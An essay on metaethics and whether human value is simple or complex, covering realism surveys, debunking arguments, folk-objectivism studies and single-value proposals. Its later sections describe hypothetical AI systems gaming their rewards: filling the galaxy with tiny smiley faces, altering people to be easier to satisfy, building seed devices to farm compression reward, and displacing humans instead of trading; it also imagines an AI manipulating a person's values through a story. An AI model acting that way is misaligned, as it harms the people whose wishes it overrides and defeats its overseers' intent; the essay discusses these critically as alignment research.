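A fair case for moral realism has to mention that most philosophers surveyed favour it. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 56.3% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% anti-realism. By 2020 the figures were about 62% and 26%. Among specialists in metaethics, realism's lead in 2009 was much smaller, at 42.5% to 38.2%.

Ord thought these figures should worry people on LessWrong, who often seemed about 98% sure of anti-realism. He couldn't see how even a specialist could justify a confidence below 30% or above 70%. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* later similarly complained that the forum's members are supremely confident about questions on which many philosophers disagree with them.

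Another participant in the 2010 discussion suggested that religion explains much of the support for realism. In the 2009 survey, 87% of philosophers of religion were realists, while 55% of philosophers of biology were anti-realists. He offered to bet at three-to-one odds that anti-realists would outnumber realists among atheist specialists in metaethics. One reply to Ord was that people's choice of field also affects such figures, because few people want to study a subject they think is empty. For example, most philosophers of religion reject atheism, but that needn't make an atheist less confident. Ord agreed about atheism but warned against assuming that other disputed views are like it.

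Carlsmith also takes realism more seriously than many in these debates do. He thinks the strongest objection to it is that it doesn't explain how people could come to know moral facts. But he sees a similar puzzle about mathematics and consciousness, and few people respond by giving up on mathematics. He thinks that if there is a moral path that every clear-sighted mind would recognise, it would be overwhelmingly important not to lose sight of it.

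All this is good reason not to dismiss realism. It is much weaker evidence for a simple morality, because the surveys measured only whether people were realists. A hedonist, someone who agrees with Ross, and someone who believes in moral facts but thinks a machine could ignore them would all give the same answer. Ord himself said that most realists lean towards naturalism, which allows a kind of realism very different from the one Yudkowsky attacks.

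### Explaining away every value except pleasure

Realists have one strong argument for simplicity. They can admit that people's moral judgements suggest there are many goods, but argue that most of those judgements are unreliable. Philosophers call this debunking. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Selection would have led them to think so even if no such duty existed, so their belief is poor evidence for the duty.

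Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer develop this argument in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*. They think it undermines many common moral beliefs but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since natural selection is unlikely to have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about their own families. They lean towards hedonism about what is good for people. Evolution explains why injuries hurt, but an animal in pain already has a motive to escape, so also believing that pain is bad wouldn't help it reproduce. That belief seems to come from knowing what pain is like.

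Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reaches a similar conclusion from disagreement instead of evolution. If four incompatible moral views are each held by a quarter of the population, at most one can be right, so at least three quarters of the people are wrong and whatever process led them to their views is unreliable. Sinhababu thinks moral disagreement is so widespread that we should give up all our moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. He says we have no good reason to believe in other values, but he doesn't say they are unreal.

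Sinhababu thinks pleasure is an exception, because people learn that it is good by looking inward at their own experience. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares this with noticing that a sound seems loud. People are rarely wrong about how loud a sound seems, even when they are wrong about what made it.

Many people look inward, though, and find only that they like pleasure. Carlsmith argues that on some versions of realism, introspection couldn't reveal any more than that. If the goodness of pleasure is something beyond both the pleasure itself and the natural world, then feeling pleasure doesn't acquaint anyone with its goodness, and the realist still has to explain how people know about it. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* describes the hedonist as answering that the goodness of pleasure is like the redness in an experience of red, where there is no gap between how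 things seem and how they are. That may be true of how pleasant an experience is, but whether the experience is good is a further question, and people disagree about it. Ross, for instance, counted pleasure as good only if it was innocent and deserved.

Sinhababu's hedonism is meant to fit a naturalistic worldview. A naturalist can avoid Carlsmith's objection by saying that goodness is pleasure. But Sterelny and Fraser are naturalists too, and they identify moral facts with facts about cooperation. The hedonist therefore needs a reason for choosing pleasure over cooperation that doesn't rely on the intuitions he says people should give up.

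Street thinks debunking goes much further than hedonists want. In her 2006 paper "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value", she asks realists how evolution's influence on our values relates to the independent moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were anywhere near the truth. If realists say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and a simpler one is that creatures who valued their own survival and their children's left more descendants, whether or not those values were correct.

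Street argues that pain is no exception. If pain is partly defined by the sufferer's wish for it to stop, then its badness may depend on that wish, as anti-realists think. If pain is instead just a sensation, which a creature could have without minding it, then evolution can explain why we mind it, because animals that didn't mind their injuries tended to die young. In that case, the judgement that pain is bad would be as suspect as the judgement that we owe more to our own children.

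De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that pain motivates people without any belief that it is bad. This isn't enough, because people easily turn strong motives into moral beliefs, so the belief that pain is bad could be a by-product of the evolved motive. Values other than pleasure may also pass their test. Selection had no obvious reason to make people value knowing about distant galaxies, so someone who thinks that knowledge is good in itself could defend it in the same way. Treating by-products as suspect would cast doubt on pain's badness as well as the value of knowledge, while accepting them would leave hedonism without its special position.

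Realists can still resist Street's argument. Dogramaci, in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, says that it relies on disagreement between us and the creatures we might have evolved into. If n people all disagree and none has better evidence than the rest, each has at best a 1-in-n chance of being right. Dogramaci replies that, on some theories of how words get their meanings, creatures who applied "wrong" to completely different acts would mean something else by it, and so wouldn't be contradicting us. This may save some of our moral beliefs, but it would save ordinary beliefs about friendship and fairness along with the belief about pain.

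Hedonism could survive a carefully limited debunking argument, but nobody seems to have a good reason for limiting the argument in exactly that way. The argument also concerns only what is good regardless of anyone's attitudes, so people could still have a dozen unrelated desires from evolution even if none of them corresponded to a moral truth.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Yudkowsky's own metaethics is hard to classify as realist or anti-realist. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he says that if you replaced the word "should" with what it stands for, you would get a very long sentence. It would include whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives and many other things, along with the arguments that would change your mind if you heard them. Nobody can write this standard out, but people use it every time they make a moral judgement.

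The standard is fixed. If someone gave you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "wrong" would still refer to the standard you use now. Yudkowsky compares rightness to the remainder when you divide a number by five. A person whose brain automatically labeled every group of objects with its remainder might wrongly suppose that the label was a physical property of the objects, like their weight. But she would be right to say that a group of 17 has a remainder of two, and her wishes couldn't change that.

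So he agrees with realists that moral claims can be true, and with anti-realists that nothing outside human minds makes anyone care about them. On his account, a paperclip maximiser has no false beliefs about morality. It knows which actions are right but cares only about which ones lead to more paperclips.

Realists object that Yudkowsky's account makes morality depend too much on the speaker. The philosopher Richard Chappell reads Yudkowsky as saying that "right" refers to certain goods because we would want them after ideal reflection. A person whose deepest desires were murderous would then mean something different by "right", and could truthfully say that murder is right. Chappell thinks this gets disagreement wrong. Suppose Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and no argument or information would ever move either of them. They still seem to disagree about the same question, but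 on Yudkowsky's account they may only mean different things by "right". The account would also imply that people can know in advance that their own most basic values are right.

Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that people can be mistaken about their deepest values, so there is still plenty to argue about. Yudkowsky also expects humans to share most of the standard because they share a brain design. That would make cases like Bob and Jane's rare, but whether they are rare is an open question in psychology.

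Anti-realists object mainly to Yudkowsky's choice of words. One participant in the 2010 discussion said it was more useful to say that people have preferences, that we call some of those preferences moral, and that there is no objective morality. He thought Yudkowsky's wording made it hard even to describe people whose moral preferences differ. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie held that ordinary moral claims are meant to state objective facts and are all false. His followers would add that Yudkowsky uses moral words to mean something other than what ordinary speakers mean. Roko thought the argument between anti-realists and modest realists was empty, like an argument about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it.

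Dai's objection was about how values change. Suppose a hostile AI posts a story online that inspires him to adopt values that suit the AI. If the right standard includes whatever arguments would move him, it is hard to say what went wrong. Yudkowsky answered that the story might contain lies or give a misleading picture of the world. Even if it didn't, one could compare the new Dai with the many people he might have become after hearing other arguments. If nearly all of them would find his new values worthless, the AI has led him astray.

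This answer assumes that most of those possible people would roughly agree, and Dai asked what would happen if they didn't. Yudkowsky said that if moral change turned out to have no consistent direction, he would have to reconsider calling it progress.

Yudkowsky's theory isn't evidence that values are complex, because it takes the complexity from his view of human psychology. The standard also includes the arguments that would change people's minds, so its length depends on what those arguments would convince people of. If enough reflection would turn everyone into a hedonist, then what is right would be simple by his own definition.

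## Mistaking feelings of value for properties of things

Yudkowsky's imaginary woman sees the remainder of every group of objects as though it were a weight. She has mistaken something her brain worked out for a property of the objects. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes called this mistake the mind projection fallacy. People may also make it about value, which could explain why they think value is simpler than it is. If goodness seems to be in things, as redness seems to be in a tomato, people have little reason to ask what went into judging them good.

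### Projection from Hume to Yudkowsky

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment* (1751), one of the classic accounts, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that reason shows people what is there, while taste adds to it by "gilding or staining" things with colours borrowed from feeling. His simplest example is a circle. Euclid explained all its qualities without mentioning its beauty, because the beauty is only the effect that the figure has on a human mind.

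Hume argued the same about blame. His example was someone who repays kindness with ill will. Ill will isn't always a crime, so it can't be what makes this a crime. The contrast between the two people's behaviour can't be either, because someone who repays ill will with kindness creates the same contrast and often deserves praise. Hume concluded that blame is a feeling that "a complication of circumstances" produces in an observer. He added that a young tree that outgrows and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as the emperor Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the tree. A realist can reply that Nero, unlike the tree, knew what he was doing, and that this is a fact about Nero whatever an observer feels.

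Hume already thought that many facts could produce a single feeling. Even so, he proposed to collect the things people approve of and look for what they had in common, and he thought usefulness was a large part of the answer. Someone can therefore avoid projecting their feelings onto things and still expect a fairly short account of what people value.

Mackie, who held that ordinary moral claims are all false, needed to explain how so many people could be wrong. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he took up Hume's idea that people mistake their feelings for properties of things. Someone disgusted by a fungus, for example, may come to think that foulness is a property of the fungus itself. Mackie thought that social life strengthens this tendency in morality, because people want others to behave in certain ways, and a demand has more authority if it seems to come from the nature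 of things than from whoever is making it. He also thought that people call something good because they want it, but come to believe that they want it because it is good.

Jaynes was mostly concerned with probability. Suppose Leila has looked at the top card of a shuffled pack and Tom hasn't. For Tom, the probability that it is the ace of spades is 1 in 52, while for Leila it is either 0 or 1. The card is the same for both of them, so the probability describes what each of them knows. If Tom thinks the 1 in 52 is a property of the card, he has projected his own ignorance onto it.

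The encyclopedia article *Mind projection fallacy* also describes a negative form of the fallacy, in which people who don't understand something conclude that nobody can. Supporters of the complexity thesis could make this mistake too.

Yudkowsky applied Jaynes's idea to attractiveness in a 2008 post, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences. The covers of old science fiction magazines showed monsters from space carrying off women in torn dresses. An alien with a different evolutionary history would be very unlikely to find a human woman attractive. Yudkowsky thinks the artists probably never asked whether it would. They saw attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, and so assumed the alien would respond to it too.

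Some readers replied that the artists had made no mistake, because they were painting for human customers, who would worry less if the monster carried off a cow instead of a woman. This seems to explain most of the covers better, though not stories like *King Kong*, in which the monster does desire the woman. Even people who like the concept have had trouble finding examples of it. The forum post *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* describes a discussion that produced essentially two examples, probability and confusing "I like this" with "this is good".

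### How one feeling could hide many considerations

Projection could hide the complexity of value in two steps. First, a person's brain combines many considerations into one feeling that something is good or bad. Then she mistakes that feeling for the perception of a simple property that any observer should be able to detect.

*Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* (Yudkowsky, 2016) focuses on how the brain combines considerations. When people imagine a universe full of tiny agents with the greatest possible pleasure, they feel that this is a bad kind of happiness. They experience this feeling as a single quantity, so the badness seems like a simple fact that should be easy to communicate. They expect to be able to yell at a machine, "Just give me high-value happiness, not this weird low-value happiness!", or to teach it the difference with a few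 examples.

A few examples may be enough to teach a machine the word "red". Human colour vision depends on three kinds of cell in the eye, so the machine needs only about three numbers to describe how a patch of colour looks. The numbers for red patches lie close together. The boundary between good and bad happiness depends on many more things, such as whether a happy person's friends exist. Yudkowsky expects this boundary to be far more irregular than the one around red, and to take far more examples to learn.

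Suppose a situation has twenty features, each either present or absent. If a single feature makes the situation good, a learner can find out which one from five well-chosen examples, because each example can rule out about half of the remaining candidates. If goodness follows no pattern, the learner needs an example of all 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The judgement is either "good" or "bad" in both cases, so nobody could tell from the judgement alone how complicated the rule behind it was.

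Human values surely fall between these extremes. Language models can now distinguish good kinds of happiness from bad ones in most everyday cases, but they learned this from an enormous amount of writing, which fits Yudkowsky's claim.

People can combine considerations without projecting the result onto the object. A wine taster may know that her enjoyment depends on her own palate and still have no idea how many things about the wine affect it. People can also believe that morality is objective without thinking it simple, as Ross did. Combining therefore seems to be the main reason people miss the complexity. Projection could make the problem worse, because someone who thinks goodness is there for anyone to see has less reason to describe it.

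Yudkowsky offers his account only as one possible reason why people underestimate complexity, and he gives no evidence for it. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* offers some indirect evidence about why a feeling of value might seem like perception. It describes similarities in how people make moral and visual choices, and suggests that these may be why moral information sometimes seems factual. Testing this would require measuring how objective each person thinks morality is.

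### Moore's simple goodness

Moore thought that goodness seems simple because it is. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he compared "good" with "yellow". Someone can define a horse by describing its parts and their arrangement, but yellow has no parts, and no definition could teach its meaning to a person who had never seen it. Moore thought goodness was equally indefinable. His main argument was that people can sensibly question any proposed definition of "good". If someone says it means "pleasant", for example, people can still ask whether pleasant things are good, which would be pointless if the two words meant the same.

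This argument doesn't show that goodness is simple. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, because the two terms don't mean the same thing, but water is H₂O. Moore's impression that goodness has no parts is also poor evidence against Yudkowsky's account, because we should expect that impression if the brain combines many considerations and people are aware only of the result.

Even if Moore was right that goodness is a simple property, a description of good things could still be very long, because one simple property can belong to a huge variety of things, just as lemons, canaries and taxis are all yellow. Tucker explains in *Simply Good* that Moore was interested in goodness that depends only on a thing's own nature, and that he thought the main task of ethics was to find out which things have it and to what degree. Moore's test was to imagine each thing existing alone. He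 also thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so nobody could calculate the value of a friendship by adding up the values of the pleasure and knowledge in it.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is a property of goodness. A good toaster and a good tennis player are good in different ways, and she saw no further property that they share. Tucker replies that Moore's theory doesn't need them to share one, because it concerns only what is good in itself. Thomson's examples still show how easily a single word can make several properties look like one.

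### Surveys of whether people think morality is objective

Mackie assumed that people ordinarily treat moral claims as objective. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, call this the dominant position among philosophers. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, tested this assumption on fifty Princeton students. The students read 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and said whether each was true, false or an opinion. They then learned that somebody disagreed with them about five of the statements, and said whether that person must be mistaken.

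Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and taste 1.34. In a second experiment, they asked 76 students whether each statement could have a correct answer, instead of whether it was true, false or an opinion. Ethical statements then scored 2.60, about the same as factual statements at 2.70.

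These scores probably overstate how objectivist the students were, because for the disagreement stage the researchers chose statements that each student felt strongly about. Across all the statements in the first experiment, the students classed ethical statements as opinions 62% of the time, and statements about conventions only 44% of the time. Their answers also varied greatly by issue, and only 13 of the 50 treated all eight ethical statements the same way. While 61% said it was true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad, only 2% said it was true that abortion is permissible, although the students on average leaned towards agreeing that it is.

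Pölzler and Wright (2019) thought that earlier researchers had counted many relativists as objectivists. A cultural relativist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on what a culture believes, can still say that when two Americans disagree about a moral question, one must be mistaken. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright therefore gave participants who answered this way a second disagreement, between two people from different cultures who each held their own culture's view. Participants who then said that both people were right counted as relativists.

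Pölzler and Wright analysed answers from 117 Americans, who first read a long explanation of the difference between moral judgements and claims about the nature of morality. About 77% of answers on morality in general were anti-realist, as were 89% of answers on particular issues. Half the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist. When they left out the follow-up questions, as earlier researchers had done, the share of realist answers on particular issues rose from 11% to 40%.

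The wording of the question matters most for racial discrimination.

| What counts as an objectivist answer | Racial discrimination | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and Darley, first experiment: the statement is true or false, not an opinion | 54% | 8% |
| Goodwin and Darley, second experiment: there can be a correct answer | 79% | 22% |
| Pölzler and Wright: who is right doesn't depend on what people or cultures believe | 2% | 14% |

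The participants and the exact statements also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the relativists. In Pölzler and Wright's study, 41% of the answers about discrimination were culturally relativist. Someone who gives such an answer can also say that there is a correct answer about discrimination, the one her own society accepts.

Pölzler and Wright's figures may be too low. Most of their questions offered more anti-realist answers than realist ones, and the long explanation may have changed some people's views. They also excluded 55 of the original 172 participants, mostly for signs of carelessness or poor understanding.

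Other researchers have found much more objectivism about serious wrongs. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described to participants a man who stabs a passer-by to test a knife, and two people who disagree about whether this is wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average rating was 5.4 when both people were American, 4.4 when one came from an isolated Amazonian tribe and 3.2 when one was an alien.

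Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants imagined the alien had misunderstood the stabbing, perhaps as a ritual the victim had agreed to. When they redesigned the study to deal with such misunderstandings, participants gave objectivist answers at high rates. The researchers conclude that people think harming someone is objectively wrong if they see the harm as unjust.

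People may also use these answers to show how tolerant they are. Moss and colleagues found that people see objectivists as less tolerant than relativists but more serious about morality. Participants also changed their answers when asked to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But only telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it isn't clear how much the desire to make a good impression influences ordinary answers.

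Lance Bush and David Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020) that most participants don't interpret the questions as researchers intend. If they're right, even the careful studies may measure something else. Researchers have tried to avoid the problem with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words into categories. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (2021) found that people leaned away from objectivism on this measure too.

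*Moral progress, knowledge and error* reports little belief in objective moral truths, even in a group that included philosophers. This is hard to reconcile with the PhilPapers surveys, where a majority supported moral realism, and is another reason to be wary of any single figure.

Mackie's premise looks false if it means that everyone regards every moral claim as objective. People who don't claim objectivity aren't making the mistake he describes, so his theory doesn't show that their moral beliefs are false. But he could still be right about many people's views of serious injustice. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019), a review of the field, reports that people are more objectivist about foreign practices that disgust them. This fits Mackie's fungus example well, although it is unclear whether experiments that induce disgust would replicate.

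The surveys are a weaker test of the mistake Yudkowsky describes. If someone had asked a magazine artist whether aliens find human women attractive, he might well have said no. His mistake, if he made one, was never considering the question, which people have to do when they answer a survey.

### Whether projection is a mistake

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1985 that people can be right to experience value as a property of things, even if it depends on human minds. He compared it to colour. A tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in good light. Redness therefore depends on how people see, but the tomato was red before anyone looked at it, and people are not mistaken when they call it red. McDowell thought Mackie had wrongly assumed that a real property must be like shape, which people can describe without mentioning how it looks to anyone. He also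 thought value differs from colour because a good thing deserves people's approval, whereas a red thing only causes them to see red. Everyone could therefore approve of something and be wrong.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn accepts that people project their attitudes but denies that this involves any error. On his view, a woman who calls cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude. If she adds that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, she is also expressing disapproval of people who would tolerate cruelty once it became popular. Neither statement attributes a mysterious property to cruelty, so she hasn't made a false claim about one. This also suggests one reason the surveys are hard to interpret, since people who say "it would still be wrong" may be expressing a moral commitment rather than a theory about morality.

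McDowell suggested in 1981 that the things a community calls kind or cruel might have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without sharing the community's concerns. Blackburn agreed that this might be so, and said it wouldn't be surprising if people were projecting their reactions. People laugh at all sorts of things, for example, and perhaps all those things have in common is that people find them funny. On either view, value could seem simple to those who respond to it and be extremely hard to describe to anyone who doesn't. People could therefore underestimate its complexity even if they are right about where value is, just as someone can be right that a tomato is red without knowing how eyes work.

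Realists argue that experiencing something as objective is some evidence that it is objective. The philosopher David McNaughton, whom Pölzler and Wright quote, says there is "a presumption that things are the way we experience them as being". He thinks people experience moral value as independent of their beliefs and feelings, so anyone who denies this independence has to give a reason for doing so.

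Pölzler and Wright answer that most of their participants didn't regard morality as objective, so any presumption should favour anti-realism instead. But another realist, David Brink, meant that people's moral thinking and practice take objectivity for granted, whatever they say when asked, and he had already said that he wasn't predicting the result of a Gallup poll. Surveys can't easily refute that claim, though realists have offered little evidence for it.

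McNaughton's reasoning implies that if goodness also seems simple, we have some reason to think it is. That reason is weak, because a feeling that combines many considerations would seem simple whether or not goodness was simple.

### Whether objectivists think value is simpler

No study seems to have tested whether people who regard value as more objective also think it is simpler. In their review, Pölzler and Wright list fourteen variables that researchers have linked to objectivism, including age, religious belief and the desire to punish, but the belief that morality is simple isn't one of them.

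The closest evidence is Stanley, Marsh and Kay's finding, in *Structure-Seeking as a Psychological Antecedent of Beliefs About Morality* (2020), that people with a greater need for structure and order in their lives are more likely to be moral objectivists. Their interpretation is that objective moral facts impose a simple and rigid structure on morality. But the "simple" structure they describe is one that stays the same whatever anyone prefers, and a very long list of rules could also stay the same.

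Researchers could test directly whether projection hides complexity by asking people the usual questions about moral disagreement, and then asking how many examples a stranger would need to learn what the respondent counts as a good life. If it does, objectivists should give lower numbers than non-objectivists who are equally religious and equally sure of their moral views.

It is important to compare equally religious people. In all three of Goodwin and Darley's experiments, people who based their ethics on God tended to be more objectivist, and many religious people also accept a long list of commandments. Without that comparison, objectivists might therefore seem to think morality is more complicated than other people do, even if projection makes each of their values look simple.

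## Thinkers who proposed a single sufficient value

Without such a study, people who think others underestimate the complexity of value mostly point to examples. Arbital, for instance, names Bentham and the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as thinkers who tried to reduce all human value to one thing. In each case it matters whether the thinker proposed that one value as sufficient or only as part of the answer.

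### Bentham's pleasures and Mill's complaint

Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, proposed one value as enough. He began *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by calling pain and pleasure humanity's "two sovereign masters", which alone determine both what people do and what they ought to do. His book lists fourteen kinds of simple pleasure, including those of skill, friendship, piety and a good name, and twelve kinds of simple pain. But he thought they all counted in the same way, according to their intensity, duration and a few other measures.

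In his 1838 essay "Bentham", John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, complained that Bentham had never noticed that people can want to be good for its own sake. Bentham's account of motives also left out honour, personal dignity, and the love of beauty, order, power and action. Mill found a passage in which Bentham said that nearly everyone loves justice, but Mill couldn't reconcile it with the rest of Bentham's philosophy.

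Mill blamed Bentham's limited understanding of human nature on his narrow life. Bentham had been healthy into his eighties, had never known dejection, and showed little interest in what other thinkers had noticed about people. Mill called his knowledge of human nature "the empiricism of one who has had little experience". Mill had suffered a long depression at twenty and credited poetry with helping him recover, so he had personal reasons to notice what Bentham's account left out.

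One of Mill's examples is Brutus, the Roman consul who sentenced his own sons to death for treason. Mill thought the act was right, because the law protected Rome's freedom, and admirable, because it took courage and self-control, but he saw nothing lovable in it. He said that Bentham judged acts only as right or wrong, as though it didn't matter whether they were admirable or lovable.

Mill nevertheless remained a utilitarian. In the same essay he called happiness "much too complex and indefinite an end" to pursue directly, and recommended more specific goals that people with different ultimate standards can agree on. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that people come to want virtue, music and health as parts of their happiness. A defender of Bentham can say something similar, since several of the motives on Mill's list could be sources of pleasure. Both arguments keep a single ultimate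 value, but on Mill's version a description of happiness would no longer be short, because it has to include all the parts.

### Harris and the meaning of "wellbeing"

Sam Harris similarly proposed wellbeing as the single value in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He asks readers to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone. He says that if the word "bad" means anything, it applies to this situation, and that every other situation is better. How to move away from that misery depends on facts about brains and the world, so Harris concludes that science can in principle answer moral questions. In the landscape of the title, height represents wellbeing, and there may be many equally high peaks that represent very different ways of living.

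Harris proposes wellbeing as a sufficient value, writing that the concept "captures all that we can intelligibly value". But he compares it to health, which nobody can define precisely although doctors use the idea every day. Health includes good eyesight, strong bones and sound sleep, and there is no formula for weighing these against each other. If wellbeing is like that, it is a convenient name for many things. Harris could accept this, because his main claim is that moral questions have true answers, and those answers needn't be simple.

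The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in a review how Harris knew that the right act is the one that most increases wellbeing, since science hadn't shown this. Ryan Born made a related argument in the winning entry of an essay contest that Harris held for his critics. Harris replied in 2014 that every science rests on unprovable assumptions, and that medicine doesn't require proof that health is worth having. This is a reasonable defence of assuming some value without proof, but it doesn't show that wellbeing is the only value we could assume.

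Whether "wellbeing" leaves anything out depends on how broadly Harris uses the word. He holds that only conscious experience can matter. Kagan's deceived businessman has the same experiences as a man whose family really loves him, so on a strict reading of Harris their lives are equally good. Harris could count being loved as part of wellbeing, but then the word would cover nearly everything people care about.

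### Hibbard's machines that love people

Harris's readers can fill in what he means by "wellbeing", but people who build a machine have to say how it will recognise what they want it to promote. The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard tried to do this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted machines whose main emotion was unconditional love for all humans.

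Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they weren't. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth.

Hibbard didn't want a machine to pursue a single number. He warned that a machine built to raise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted it to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention to whichever one needs it.

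In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the plan as an example of technical failure, asking whether a machine with this reward would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build something that reads expressions better than people do and wouldn't mistake a tiny drawing for a happy person. He added that he had already revised the design so that machines would keep learning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the test.

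Yudkowsky replied the next day that the machine would seem foolish only to someone who already knew what the programmers meant. A young machine can't make microscopic faces, so nobody would have marked them as a mistake during its training. Once it could make them, its programmers' frowns would count for very little against trillions of tiny smiles. He saw no relevant difference in the revised design.

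Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had described trivial failures of primitive systems, not a general problem. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a broad framework, with one kind of neural network.

Hibbard was right that machines would learn to tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person, which current models do easily. That doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky because, as Grace's critics pointed out, the highest-scoring face may still be strange, though the tiny faces were only one guess about what it would look like.

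Six years later, Hibbard himself found a more serious fault. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, says the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Better recognition of happiness wouldn't prevent this, because the altered people really would be satisfied. The plan had left out people's wish not to have a machine redesign them. After this admission, Hibbard considered the argument about smiling faces moot and replaced the plan.

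### Schmidhuber's drive to compress

Schmidhuber, who helped lay the groundwork for modern neural networks, started from curiosity instead of happiness. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that science, art, music and jokes all come from a drive to find shorter descriptions of what one has observed. Among comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful whatever takes the fewest bits to store, given what she already knows. How interesting something is depends on how fast its beauty is growing:

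I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t)/∂t,

where B is the beauty of the data D to an observer at time t, and I is how interesting she finds it. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and so is a screen full of static, because nobody can compress it. Suppose a machine's recordings of falling objects take up a million bits, and learning the law of gravity cuts this to 400,000. The machine gets a reward of 600,000 for the discovery, and nothing more once it has finished learning.

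Yudkowsky raised an objection when Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the objection. A machine that wanted only the reward Schmidhuber proposed could build a device that produces complicated data from a short "seed" and then reveals the seed. If a 100-bit seed generates a million random-looking bits, the reveal lets the machine replace those million bits with the seed and a short program. The machine could repeat this with another device a moment later. Keeping human scientists and artists alive would be a much slower way to earn the reward.

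The objection seems right about a machine with no other goal. Schmidhuber's defenders could say that the machine would get bored once it had learned the trick, but the devices could keep changing the code, and his rule rewards the machine whenever it learns to store its history in fewer bits.

It is less clear that Schmidhuber thought compression was all that mattered. Arbital describes his idea as an attempt to reduce all human value to compression, and If Anyone Builds It presents it as a recommendation to give superintelligent machines one overriding goal. But in his paper, Schmidhuber writes that many systems have real goals besides satisfying their curiosity. The theory also isn't meant to explain the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss.

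A reporter who covered the 2009 talk live for The New Atlantis (2009) likewise described a theory of art, science and humour. The reporter thought even that claim went too far, because people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting enjoy the painting itself, not a short formula that might lie behind it. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber says attempts to ensure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", and that the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good. He would probably have answered differently if he believed that compression was the whole of morality.

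His predictions about how AIs would treat people have also varied. In 2017 The Hindu quoted him in a headline as saying that AIs would be very interested in people. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in each other, and not so much in "frogs and humans and ants".

### Hall's hope that intelligence brings morality

The American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall hoped that intelligence would go a long way toward making machines moral. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall points out that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. He also cites World Bank figures from 2006, in which wealth per person was about $439,000 in rich countries and $7,500 in poor ones. About 80% of the wealth in rich countries was intangible, in forms such as education, trustworthy institutions and the rule of law.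 Hall concludes that cheating benefits the cheater only in the very short term, and that smarter beings are more likely to understand this.

Muehlhauser and Helm reply that IQ has little to do with machine intelligence. The link between IQ and crime may depend on features of human brains and societies that machines don't share. They also suspect that people expect intelligent machines to be good partly because people like intelligence and so associate it with other things they like.

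Hall also argues from trade. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. If you give him twelve widgets for all his doohickeys, you save half an hour and he saves four hours. Hall concludes that even machines far more productive than people will gain by trading with them.

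The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that you can't take Joe's workshop. If another machine could use the same space and electricity to make 64 widgets a day, a powerful AI that cared only about widgets would get more of them by replacing Joe than by trading with him. Honesty is the best policy among people who need each other, but Hall himself warns that AIs may differ so much in ability that they have less reason to return favours.

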